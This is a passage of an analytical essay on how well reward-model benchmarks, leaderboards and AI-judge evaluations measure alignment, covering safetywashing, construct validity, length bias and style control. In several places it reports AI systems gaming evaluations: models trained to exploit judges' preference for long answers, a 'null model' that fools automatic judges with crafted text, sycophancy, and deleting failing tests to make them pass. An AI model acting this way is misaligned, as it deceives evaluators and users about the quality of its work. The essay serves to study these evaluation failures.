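All these benchmarks treat one response as better for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer that covers those points and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for answers that cover the points and 4.3 to 4.7 for those that avoid them. On the user's own points, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5.

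The best reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area. In the main test, however, the reward models saw the question and the answers but no information about the user. They could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people want, or by detecting the small difference in general quality between the answers. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's history directly to the prompt. It recovered, and often passed the original level, when another model first turned that history into a list of likely wishes.

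Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model improves a policy. They used six reward models to improve a very small policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and an AI judge graded the results using the user's list of points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They describe this relation as strong, mainly because two earlier personalized benchmarks did worse and measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking look better. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They show that each model's accuracy is precise to within about three points, but that doesn't make up for having only six models.

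### What counts as a better model

The researchers all describe their outcome as downstream performance, meaning how good the policy is once the reward has done its work, but they measure very different things:

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven general tests | 0.87 |
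| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine general tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the broken rewards |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | −0.28 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight general tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
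| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | AI judge with the user's wishes | 0.37 |

In three of the seven rows, a better model means one that scores higher on general tests, so a good correlation there shows only that scores on one leaderboard track scores on another. Where another reward model stands in for true quality, the experiment can show how errors in a reward affect training, but not whether people would like the result. Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained models. Their voters may respond to style as well as substance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores for style, the best model's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32.

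Ma and colleagues used the test closest to a user's intentions, since the judge had a list of what each person wanted. It gave one of the weaker correlations, but that may not mean much because the test used six reward models and a tiny policy.

A model's average over general tests can also rise while it gets worse at following instructions. The best policy of Lai and colleagues gained 7.8 points on average, but all of the gain came from three conversation tests graded by AI judges, and its scores on the other five tests fell slightly. With one of their smaller reward models, the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 59.7, while its score on IFBench, a test of obeying precise instructions, dropped from 32.0 to 26.9.

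This limited evidence is fairly favourable to the reward model of Zeng and colleagues. Its RewardBench average rose from 56 to 70, in the lower part of the scale, where a higher score does seem to predict a better policy. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, a reward model that scored 54 on the original RewardBench left the policy's scores on general tests unchanged, one that scored 68 raised them by about two points, and those that scored between 76 and 86 raised them by five or six. The two sets of RewardBench averages are calculated slightly differently, but the gain probably did make the reward model more useful for training.

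Here, however, "useful" means better at general tests. None of the seven comparisons reports whether the trained models refused dangerous requests, flattered users or took shortcuts when nobody was checking, so we can't tell from them how a reward model that scores no better than guessing on Safety affects the policy trained with it. Frick and colleagues even removed potentially harmful conversations from their data.

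A developer who relied on average scores could easily choose a reward model that is worse on safety. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data from different starting models. The one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 73.3 on RewardBench 2 and scored 79.8 on Safety, while the one based on Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 68.2 and scored 89.8 on Safety. The model with the higher average made about twice as many errors on the Safety prompts.

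## What leaderboards of fixed-answer questions measure

In several of the reward-model studies, a policy counts as better when its average score on general tests rises, and the reward-learning papers use the Open LLM Leaderboard average in the same way. A higher average is evidence of better alignment only if alignment affects scores on those tests.

### What became of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face built the leaderboard to make results comparable. According to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, its RLHF team had tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible, because developers gave no code or used prompts that favoured their own model. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order.

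By 2024 the original tests had become too easy. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that models were approaching human-level performance on popular tests, and describes replacements meant to be harder to pass and to game. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, list the six tests in the leaderboard's second version: BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR (reasoning), MMLU-Pro (exam questions), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science) and IFEval (obeying explicit instructions). The second version does not include TruthfulQA, which supplied most of the gain from Zeng and colleagues' alternating algorithm.

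Only IFEval measures something close to alignment. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that software can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Following such instructions is part of doing what a user wants, but only the part that the user can state exactly. For example, a model told to make all of a program's tests pass can satisfy that instruction by deleting the failing tests, which is not what the programmer wanted.

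In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had been rejecting correct answers to MATH problems over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, though the models themselves had not changed. Spread over six tests, that rise adds about 0.8 points to the overall average, or half the headline gain of Li and colleagues.

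Soon afterwards, on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced the board's retirement on Hugging Face's site and recommended other leaderboards, starting with Chatbot Arena. Fourrier, who worked on the board at Hugging Face, says it evaluated about 11,000 open models over two years. In late 2026 people who want one number for a model's general ability tend to use an index that combines many benchmarks, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index or the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI. Such an index could include a test of instruction following, as the second leaderboard did, but readers couldn't tell from a rise in the total whether that test had contributed.

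### What a score is evidence for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric to judge its construct validity. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Someone who reads a GSM8K gain as better alignment keeps the task and the metric but changes the phenomenon from mathematical reasoning to alignment. GSM8K may be a valid test of mathematical reasoning and still give no support to a claim about alignment.

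Tests designed for alignment have troubles of their own. Bean and 28 other reviewers went through 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, of which about 8% concerned alignment. They found that these often target something without an agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Across all 445, about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, so these percentages are approximate.)

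Two fairly direct ways to check what a test measures are to see whether its scores simply track general ability and whether they agree with scores on other tests of the same concept.

### The capability component

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried the first of these checks on a wide range of safety tests. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their procedure has four steps:

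1. Put the scores of many models on many capability tests in a table, and rescale each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighting of the tests under which the models' totals differ most. This is the first principal component, here called the capability component.
3. Give each model a capability score, which is its total under that weighting.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety test. It is 1 if the two put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

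In symbols, the capability score of model *i* is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j\,z_{ij},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j^2=1$$

where *z_ij* is the model's rescaled score on test *j* and *w_j* is the weight of that test. For the main analysis, Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests. The single component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the scores.

That figure is less mysterious than it looks. Any two of the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would explain

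$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,\bar r}{b}=\frac{1+11\times 0.675}{12}\approx 0.70$$

of the variance, and all 12 weights would be equal. The real weights can't be far from equal, since most of the tests correlate with the component at between 0.80 and 0.90. A model's capability score is therefore close to its plain average over the rescaled tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard also published a plain average, and five of its original six tests (ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande, MMLU and GSM8K) are among the 12 that define the component. Across models, then, the leaderboard average is very nearly a measurement of the capability component.

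TruthfulQA is the exception, since Ren and colleagues treated it as a safety test and kept it out of the component. It follows the component anyway:

| Test | What it asks of the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer over a common misconception | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Hold a conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 0.787 |
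| Chatbot Arena | Win the votes of visitors | 0.621 |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that software can check | 0.578 |
| RuLES, adversarial version | Keep to a rule when the user tries to talk it out of doing so | 0.161 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without doing harm or seeking power | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability scores about as strongly as maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (0.815).

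These correlations are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 0.9, and one of −0.50 with a true value anywhere from −0.1 to −0.75. Eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, so the effective sample is even smaller. But the difference between the ETHICS and sycophancy correlations is far too large to be due to chance.

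### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

ETHICS tests whether a model can tell that an action is wrong, and more capable models can. The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing moral knowledge from propensities, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, since scores on a test of propensities could also correlate with capability. Their results on BBQ, a test of social bias, give a reason for the warning. Accuracy correlates with capability at 0.768 on questions where the passage settles the answer, while the score on ambiguous questions correlates at −0.373.

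TruthfulQA measures whether a model's answers are true, which is different from whether the model is honest, meaning that it says what it believes. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it is being honest but loses marks. The benchmark also gives marks to a model that selects the right option, even if that model would not tell a user the truth under pressure.

Ren and colleagues also ran the test in a form where the model writes an answer of a sentence or two and GPT-4o grades it. Among chat models, the share of truthful answers had a correlation of only 0.328 with capability. The correlation rose to 0.729 when an answer also had to be informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a weak model can score well on the looser measure by saying little, and the extra ability of a strong model shows up in truths that are of some use to the reader. The multiple-choice form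 can't tell these apart, as nobody has to write anything. (Ren and colleagues scored it by the single best option, and the leaderboard by the share of probability on all true options, so 0.812 may not be exactly right for the leaderboard's version.)

### When only the fine-tuning changes

All these correlations are across different models, from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to Falcon with 180 billion. A fine-tuning paper compares the same model before and after training, so a correlation across models of very different sizes doesn't settle what a gain from fine-tuning means.

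Psychologists know this problem as restriction of range. Suppose a test score is the sum of a part due to capability and an unrelated part due to everything else. A correlation of 0.81 means that capability accounts for 0.81², or 66%, of the variance, and everything else for 34%. Now take a group of models that all come from one base model, and suppose capability varies only a tenth as much among them while the rest varies as before. Capability's share of the original variance falls from 0.66 to 0.0066, and the correlation becomes

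$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0066}{0.0066+0.34}}\approx 0.14$$

Within this group, a gain on the test would nearly always come from something other than capability, even though the test appears to measure capability when all models are compared.

One of Ren and colleagues' own cases works the same way. The Brier score, which should be low, measures how well a model's stated confidence fits its record. For the model's chosen answers it splits into two terms:

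$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the confidence and *p_c* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. A model that always gives 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. If a developer trains it to give 70% confidence instead, the score improves to 0.21, entirely because of better calibration. A more capable model that gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, though it is no better calibrated than the first model was before training. Across models, the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 0.955. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration when the model is held constant.

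They still don't recommend it. They argue that holding the model constant is only a convention, and that once a score becomes popular, developers will raise it the easy way, by using a bigger model. That is a good argument about how a field should choose its benchmarks, but it has less force against a paper that did hold the base model constant, as the reward-learning papers did.

In those papers, TruthfulQA scores rose by about 10 points while MMLU scores fell, so a rise in general capability can hardly explain the gains. This supports the alignment reading only slightly, because the "everything else" in the calculation above includes any change in behaviour that affects the score. Better alignment is one possible change, but so are a new habit of preferring the more cautious option and greater familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

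### Capability can help alignment

A high correlation may also arise because more capable models follow people's intentions better, and so score better on alignment tests. Someone who asks for a contract summary that includes every deadline is more likely to get it from a model that can understand the contract. If alignment means behaving as people intend, greater ability removes one common cause of failure, and an alignment test should register that improvement.

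Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that a safety property which improves with scale will probably keep improving without dedicated work. They object to giving such gains credit as safety progress and spending safety effort on them, because a method that only makes models more capable hasn't changed the balance between safety and capability, and the same gain in capability can make a model more dangerous if misused. On tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, more capable models were clearly more hazardous, with correlations between capability and safety of −0.81 to −0.88.

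Capability seems to help a model keep a rule most when the difficulty lies in understanding the rule, and much less when a user is pushing against it. In the RuLES tests, which give a model a rule to keep during a conversation, scores correlate with capability at 0.416 in straightforward cases, 0.235 when the user makes unrelated requests, and 0.161 when the user tries to trick the model into breaking the rule. Capability appears to make sycophancy worse, possibly because a more capable model is better at working out what the user would like to hear, though Ren and colleagues' data can't show the cause.

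Across models, a higher leaderboard average is probably weak evidence of better alignment on routine requests, but it is evidence of worse alignment when it comes to flattery. A reader who sees only the average can't know which kind of behaviour a new method has changed.

### Do alignment tests agree with one another?

If general tests are a poor measure of alignment, the obvious alternative is a test named for safety or ethics. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. **Convergent validity** means that measurements of the same concept agree, as the readings of two thermometers should. **Discriminant validity** means that measurements of different concepts, such as the readings of a thermometer and a barometer, agree less.

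They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. One of these, bAbI, consists of simple questions about stories, with an instruction to respond with a single word. For 52 of the 1,000 questions, the correct answer is a route of two steps, such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction gets these wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all of them.

On the remaining 48, capability tests that share a concept ranked the models in similar orders, but safety tests often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests with the same label had correlations near or below zero, so a model could score well on one bias test and badly on another.

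Desai and colleagues then repeated the comparison question by question, using a simple model from educational testing in which

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly})=\sigma(\theta_i-d_j)$$

Here θ is the model's level on some trait and *d* is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the study fitted one version in which a model has the same θ on both and another in which it has a separate θ for each. It then compared how well the two versions predicted answers left out of the fitting, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate θs barely raise the AUC, one trait is enough to describe both benchmarks.

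| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests of the same concept | 0.012 |
| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| Two safety tests of the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

An ethics test and a capability test measure a shared trait about as well as two capability tests do, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' result for ETHICS. Two safety tests with the same label do this less well. Tests of refusal and over-refusal do it worst, because models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. RewardBench's Safety category is designed around the same tradeoff. When a developer reports only a refusal score, a higher score may just mean that the model is more cautious.

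Desai and colleagues say the weak agreement between alignment benchmarks might mean that the tests are bad, or that "bias" or "refusal" covers several different things. They compare the second case to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not go together. Either way, one alignment benchmark can't substitute for another, and a gain on one is evidence about the concept as that benchmark defines it.

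They also tested whether individual benchmarks fit their labels. BBQ's accuracy score is meant to measure bias, but its model rankings are closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. They had classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge test from the start, following an earlier large benchmark study. The results supported other labels. For example, a benchmark for over-refusal was much closer to its own group than to any capability.

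### The format of the question

Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept. They compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and predicted how closely any two would agree from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, written answers matched to a key, or written answers graded by an AI judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified format only by whether an AI judge graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept dropped to about zero.

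The second comparison is weaker than it looks because nearly every refusal test in their list uses an AI judge and none of the reasoning tests does. Grouping the tests by whether they use a judge is therefore almost the same as grouping them by whether they test refusal. The three-way comparison has less of this overlap, and format still comes out ahead. Also, the rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal resemble those from other multiple-choice tests more than those from refusal tests with written answers, which suggests that picking the safe option from a list and declining a request are different skills.

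Five of the six tests on the first Open LLM Leaderboard compare the probabilities of listed options. All five may therefore partly measure how a model handles listed options, and fine-tuning that changes this could move all five scores without changing much else. Desai and colleagues found the same patterns in models from before and after October 2024. They didn't remove the capability component before comparing benchmarks, but they list doing so as future work.

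### Practice for the test

A model can also do well because its training happened to include similar questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pretraining data to resemble one of ten benchmarks at a time. Each resulting model was best, or tied for best, on the benchmark its data was selected to resemble. Selecting data to resemble Winogrande also raised scores on another language test but lowered them on MMLU.

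Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to cancel the effect by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With it, the average τ was 0.76, or 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

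After the models were given equal practice, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%. The unexplained share fell by more than half, from 30% to 14%, which weakens the case that the part of a score unexplained by capability reflects alignment. TruthfulQA was not one of the 24 benchmarks, so its unexplained part might be different.

Zhang and colleagues included many models in two versions, the base model and the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one direct ranking on question answering, the base Gemma-2-9B came first and its instruction-tuned version 17th, while the base Qwen2.5-14B came second and its tuned version 24th. After equal practice, the Gemma models came first and second and the Qwen models third and fourth. Tuning meant to make the models more useful assistants had lowered them many places on the leaderboard, but a little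 practice removed almost all of the difference. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's result on a fixed-answer test without much changing what the model can learn to do.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reaches a similar result without any training questions, by using reinforcement learning on the test itself. GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of school mathematics, ranked models quite differently at first and much more alike afterwards. ("Alignment" in that title means fitting a model to a task, one more sense of the word.)

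A useful check on the reward-learning papers would be to give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same practice on GSM8K or ARC, then measure how much of the gain remains. If the gain vanished, the method had mostly taught the model to handle the test. But this check is of limited use for judging alignment. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as a model's potential, which is close to capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. Alignment concerns how the model behaves in the form users receive, and the extra practice might erase the differences in behaviour that matter to them.

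### Which questions carry the information

An average gives every question the same weight within its test. Gutierrez and colleagues asked whether different weights would make the second Open LLM Leaderboard a better guide to what people prefer. They had question-by-question results for 4,364 models. If *x_im* records whether model *i* answered question *m* correctly, the model's new score is

$$s_i=\sum_m w_m\,x_{im}$$

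and they chose the weights to minimise log(1 + exp(−(*s_i* − *s_j*))) over pairs in which model *i* is the preferred one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, applied to whole models instead of single responses.

Nobody had collected human preferences for thousands of models, so reward models supplied them by scoring each model's responses to the IFEval prompts. Gutierrez and colleagues left IFEval out of the reweighted tests, learned the weights from models below a certain size, and tried them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations with the simulated preferences were:

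| Preference and reward model | Plain average | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The plain average is almost useless here. Its margins of error are about 0.16 or more, so the two helpfulness figures can't be distinguished from zero. Ren and colleagues found strong correlations, and restriction of range is a likely reason for the difference, since models above 70 billion parameters are much more alike in ability. Many of the board's thousands of entries are also presumably fine-tuned versions of a few base models, which makes the comparison more like the one in a fine-tuning paper.

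The reweighted scores are more encouraging, because they mean that some fixed-answer questions do carry information about preferred behaviour, which the average hides. How much this has to do with alignment depends on the reward models. ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty scores give nearly identical results, which suggests that both may reflect one general idea of a good response. Any bias toward a particular style would also carry over into the weights. The weights also describe models whose developers weren't training for them. If developers began to train for the highly weighted questions, the link to preferences could weaken, as it does when a policy exploits a reward model.

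### Averages and consistency

Even a score that measures ability well doesn't measure how consistent a model is. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly, and each question is asked five times. If the model always misses the same questions, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly all five times. If each try has an independent 97% chance of success, that figure falls to about 86% (0.97⁵).

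The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. Suppose a model repairs the programmer's code properly in 97 runs out of 100 and deletes the failing tests in the other three. Its average score would be 97%, but over a week of 50 such runs it would have about a 78% chance of deleting failing tests at least once.

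## What leaderboards decided by AI judges and human votes measure

On preference leaderboards, a person or an AI judge reads two whole replies and picks the better one. This comes closer to measuring whether a reply to a vague request was what the person wanted, which fixed-answer tests of economics or arithmetic can't measure. Zeng and colleagues used MT-Bench for this purpose, and many other fine-tuning papers rely on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or the Chatbot Arena.

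### From comparisons to a ranking

**AlpacaEval** has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The model under test and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

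**Arena-Hard** (Arena-Hard-Auto) compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline, an older GPT-4. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an AI judge first writes its own answer to each question, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice per question, swapping the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour one position. Software then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the 1,000 judgements and reports a win rate over the baseline.

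Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors vote between two anonymous models' replies or declare a tie. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, a model appears on the leaderboard only if the public can use it and it has received at least 1,000 votes.

Arena also fits the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength per model, and stretches the result onto a scale borrowed from chess. On that scale, the expected win rate of model A over model B is

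$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's rating. In 2024, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gave the 27-billion-parameter version a rating of 1218 and the 9-billion one 1187. The gap is 31 points, and 10 to the power of −31/400 is about 0.84, so the larger model should win 1/1.84, or 54%, of their contests. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated 1116, it should win 64%. Differences that look large on the leaderboard can therefore be hard to notice in use. Someone who tried both Gemma models on ten prompts would have little chance of telling which one had the higher rating.

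### The case for asking people

The person who votes on the Arena also wrote the prompt and knows what they meant, which matters for alignment. If a user asks for a short, friendly email to a landlord and one model writes a legal threat, the user doesn't need an answer key to tell which model misunderstood. Users also write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply train on a fixed list of answers.

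AI judges are a cheap substitute for human votes, which are slow to collect. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Whole rankings agree better than single judgements because individual errors partly cancel. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena was 0.94, and Dubois and colleagues raised it to 0.98 by correcting for the length of responses.

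Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on four boards and found that the two preference boards agreed with each other, as did the two that use questions with known answers:

| Pair of boards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both known answers) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (both preferences) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
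| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The correlation of 0.81 comes from only eight models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the pattern is suggestive at best. It fits the earlier finding that leaderboards with the same scoring format tend to agree.

These correlations support using an AI judge to predict voters' preferences. They are much weaker evidence that voters prefer the better-aligned model, because a judge that shared all the voters' weaknesses would match their votes perfectly.

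### Length

Dubois and colleagues gave models one extra instruction, either to be as concise as possible or to answer with as much detail as possible. The models themselves didn't change, but their AlpacaEval win rates did:

| Model | Win rate | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected for length | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
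| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected for length | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt was worth 14 points to GPT-4 Turbo. Many published fine-tuning methods claim smaller gains than that.

The correction starts by predicting the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the answer's length relative to the baseline's, and the instruction's difficulty.

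$$P(m \succ b)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, ℓ the length of a response, and *s* the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

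For two equally good models with φ = 1, if the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The raw win rate is then σ(0.76), or 68%. Setting the length term to zero brings the win rate back to 50%.

On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places after the correction, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long dropped eight places, as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that developers had, knowingly or not, trained these models to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

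The correction removes only part of the effect of length. Claude 2.1's corrected score still moves by 12 points depending on the length instruction, though some of that may be fair, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one fine-tuned Llama model could score from 23% to 29% on the corrected board, depending on the length it was told to aim for. Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat their own method by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and keeping only the strongest ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the formula attributed the losses to shortness. Adding a penalty on extreme values of φ only lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

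Length may deserve some weight. Someone who asks how to prepare for surgery may well want the longer answer. The length correction removes the judge's average preference for longer answers, whether or not a particular user shares it.

### Formatting and other biases in the votes

People are also swayed by presentation, so Arena offers a similar correction called style control. It adds measurable differences between the two replies, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley-Terry model:

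$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big)$$

Each *z* is one such difference, and each β measures how strongly it affects votes. Ranking models by θ alone leaves out the part of their success that those features explain. In Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment, style explained only about a sixth of the best model's lead over its starting model.

The same device can handle other biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into a contest partway through. In those votes, people favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. A correction like this works only for features that somebody has thought of and can measure, and it would be hard to define a *z* for how confident a reply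 sounds.

### Sarcasm costs more than a false statement

Feuer and colleagues asked AI judges to rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness separately, and to give an overall score. Across the models they compared, and averaged over four judges, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

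That 0.999 may exaggerate the role of style. The judge gave all its ratings together, so it may have liked a response overall and then rated its style to match. A second experiment gets around this by changing one thing at a time. The researchers altered every response from their highest-scoring model and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score was lost:

| Change to the responses | Share of the score lost |
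|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

If the model had started with a win rate of 40%, a false fact in every response would have lowered it to about 35%, and sarcasm to under 2%. The comparison isn't quite even, since one wrong fact changes a few words of a long answer while sarcasm changes all of it. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also a small model that may miss errors a stronger one would catch. Even so, a user who acts on the answer would usually prefer a rude, correct answer to a polite one with a false fact, and a relative loss of 13% is small for a fault in every response.

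Feuer and colleagues use this to explain why a fine-tuned Llama with only 8 billion parameters outranked GPT-4. The Llama model had learned to write long, polite, lecturing replies to everything.

In an extreme case, researchers built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the prompt. With text crafted to influence the judge, it earned very high win rates on automatic benchmarks. No honest fine-tuning method would produce such text by accident, but a high win rate evidently doesn't guarantee that the winning replies relate to the requests.

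### What SFT and preference training each improved

Feuer and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on a judge's taste, so they combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". Its 152,380 items are in three groups. Tests of world knowledge stand in for honesty, tests of instruction following for helpfulness, and safety tests for harmlessness.

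They then looked at models that had first gone through SFT and afterwards through DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs:

| SFT data | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu | then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
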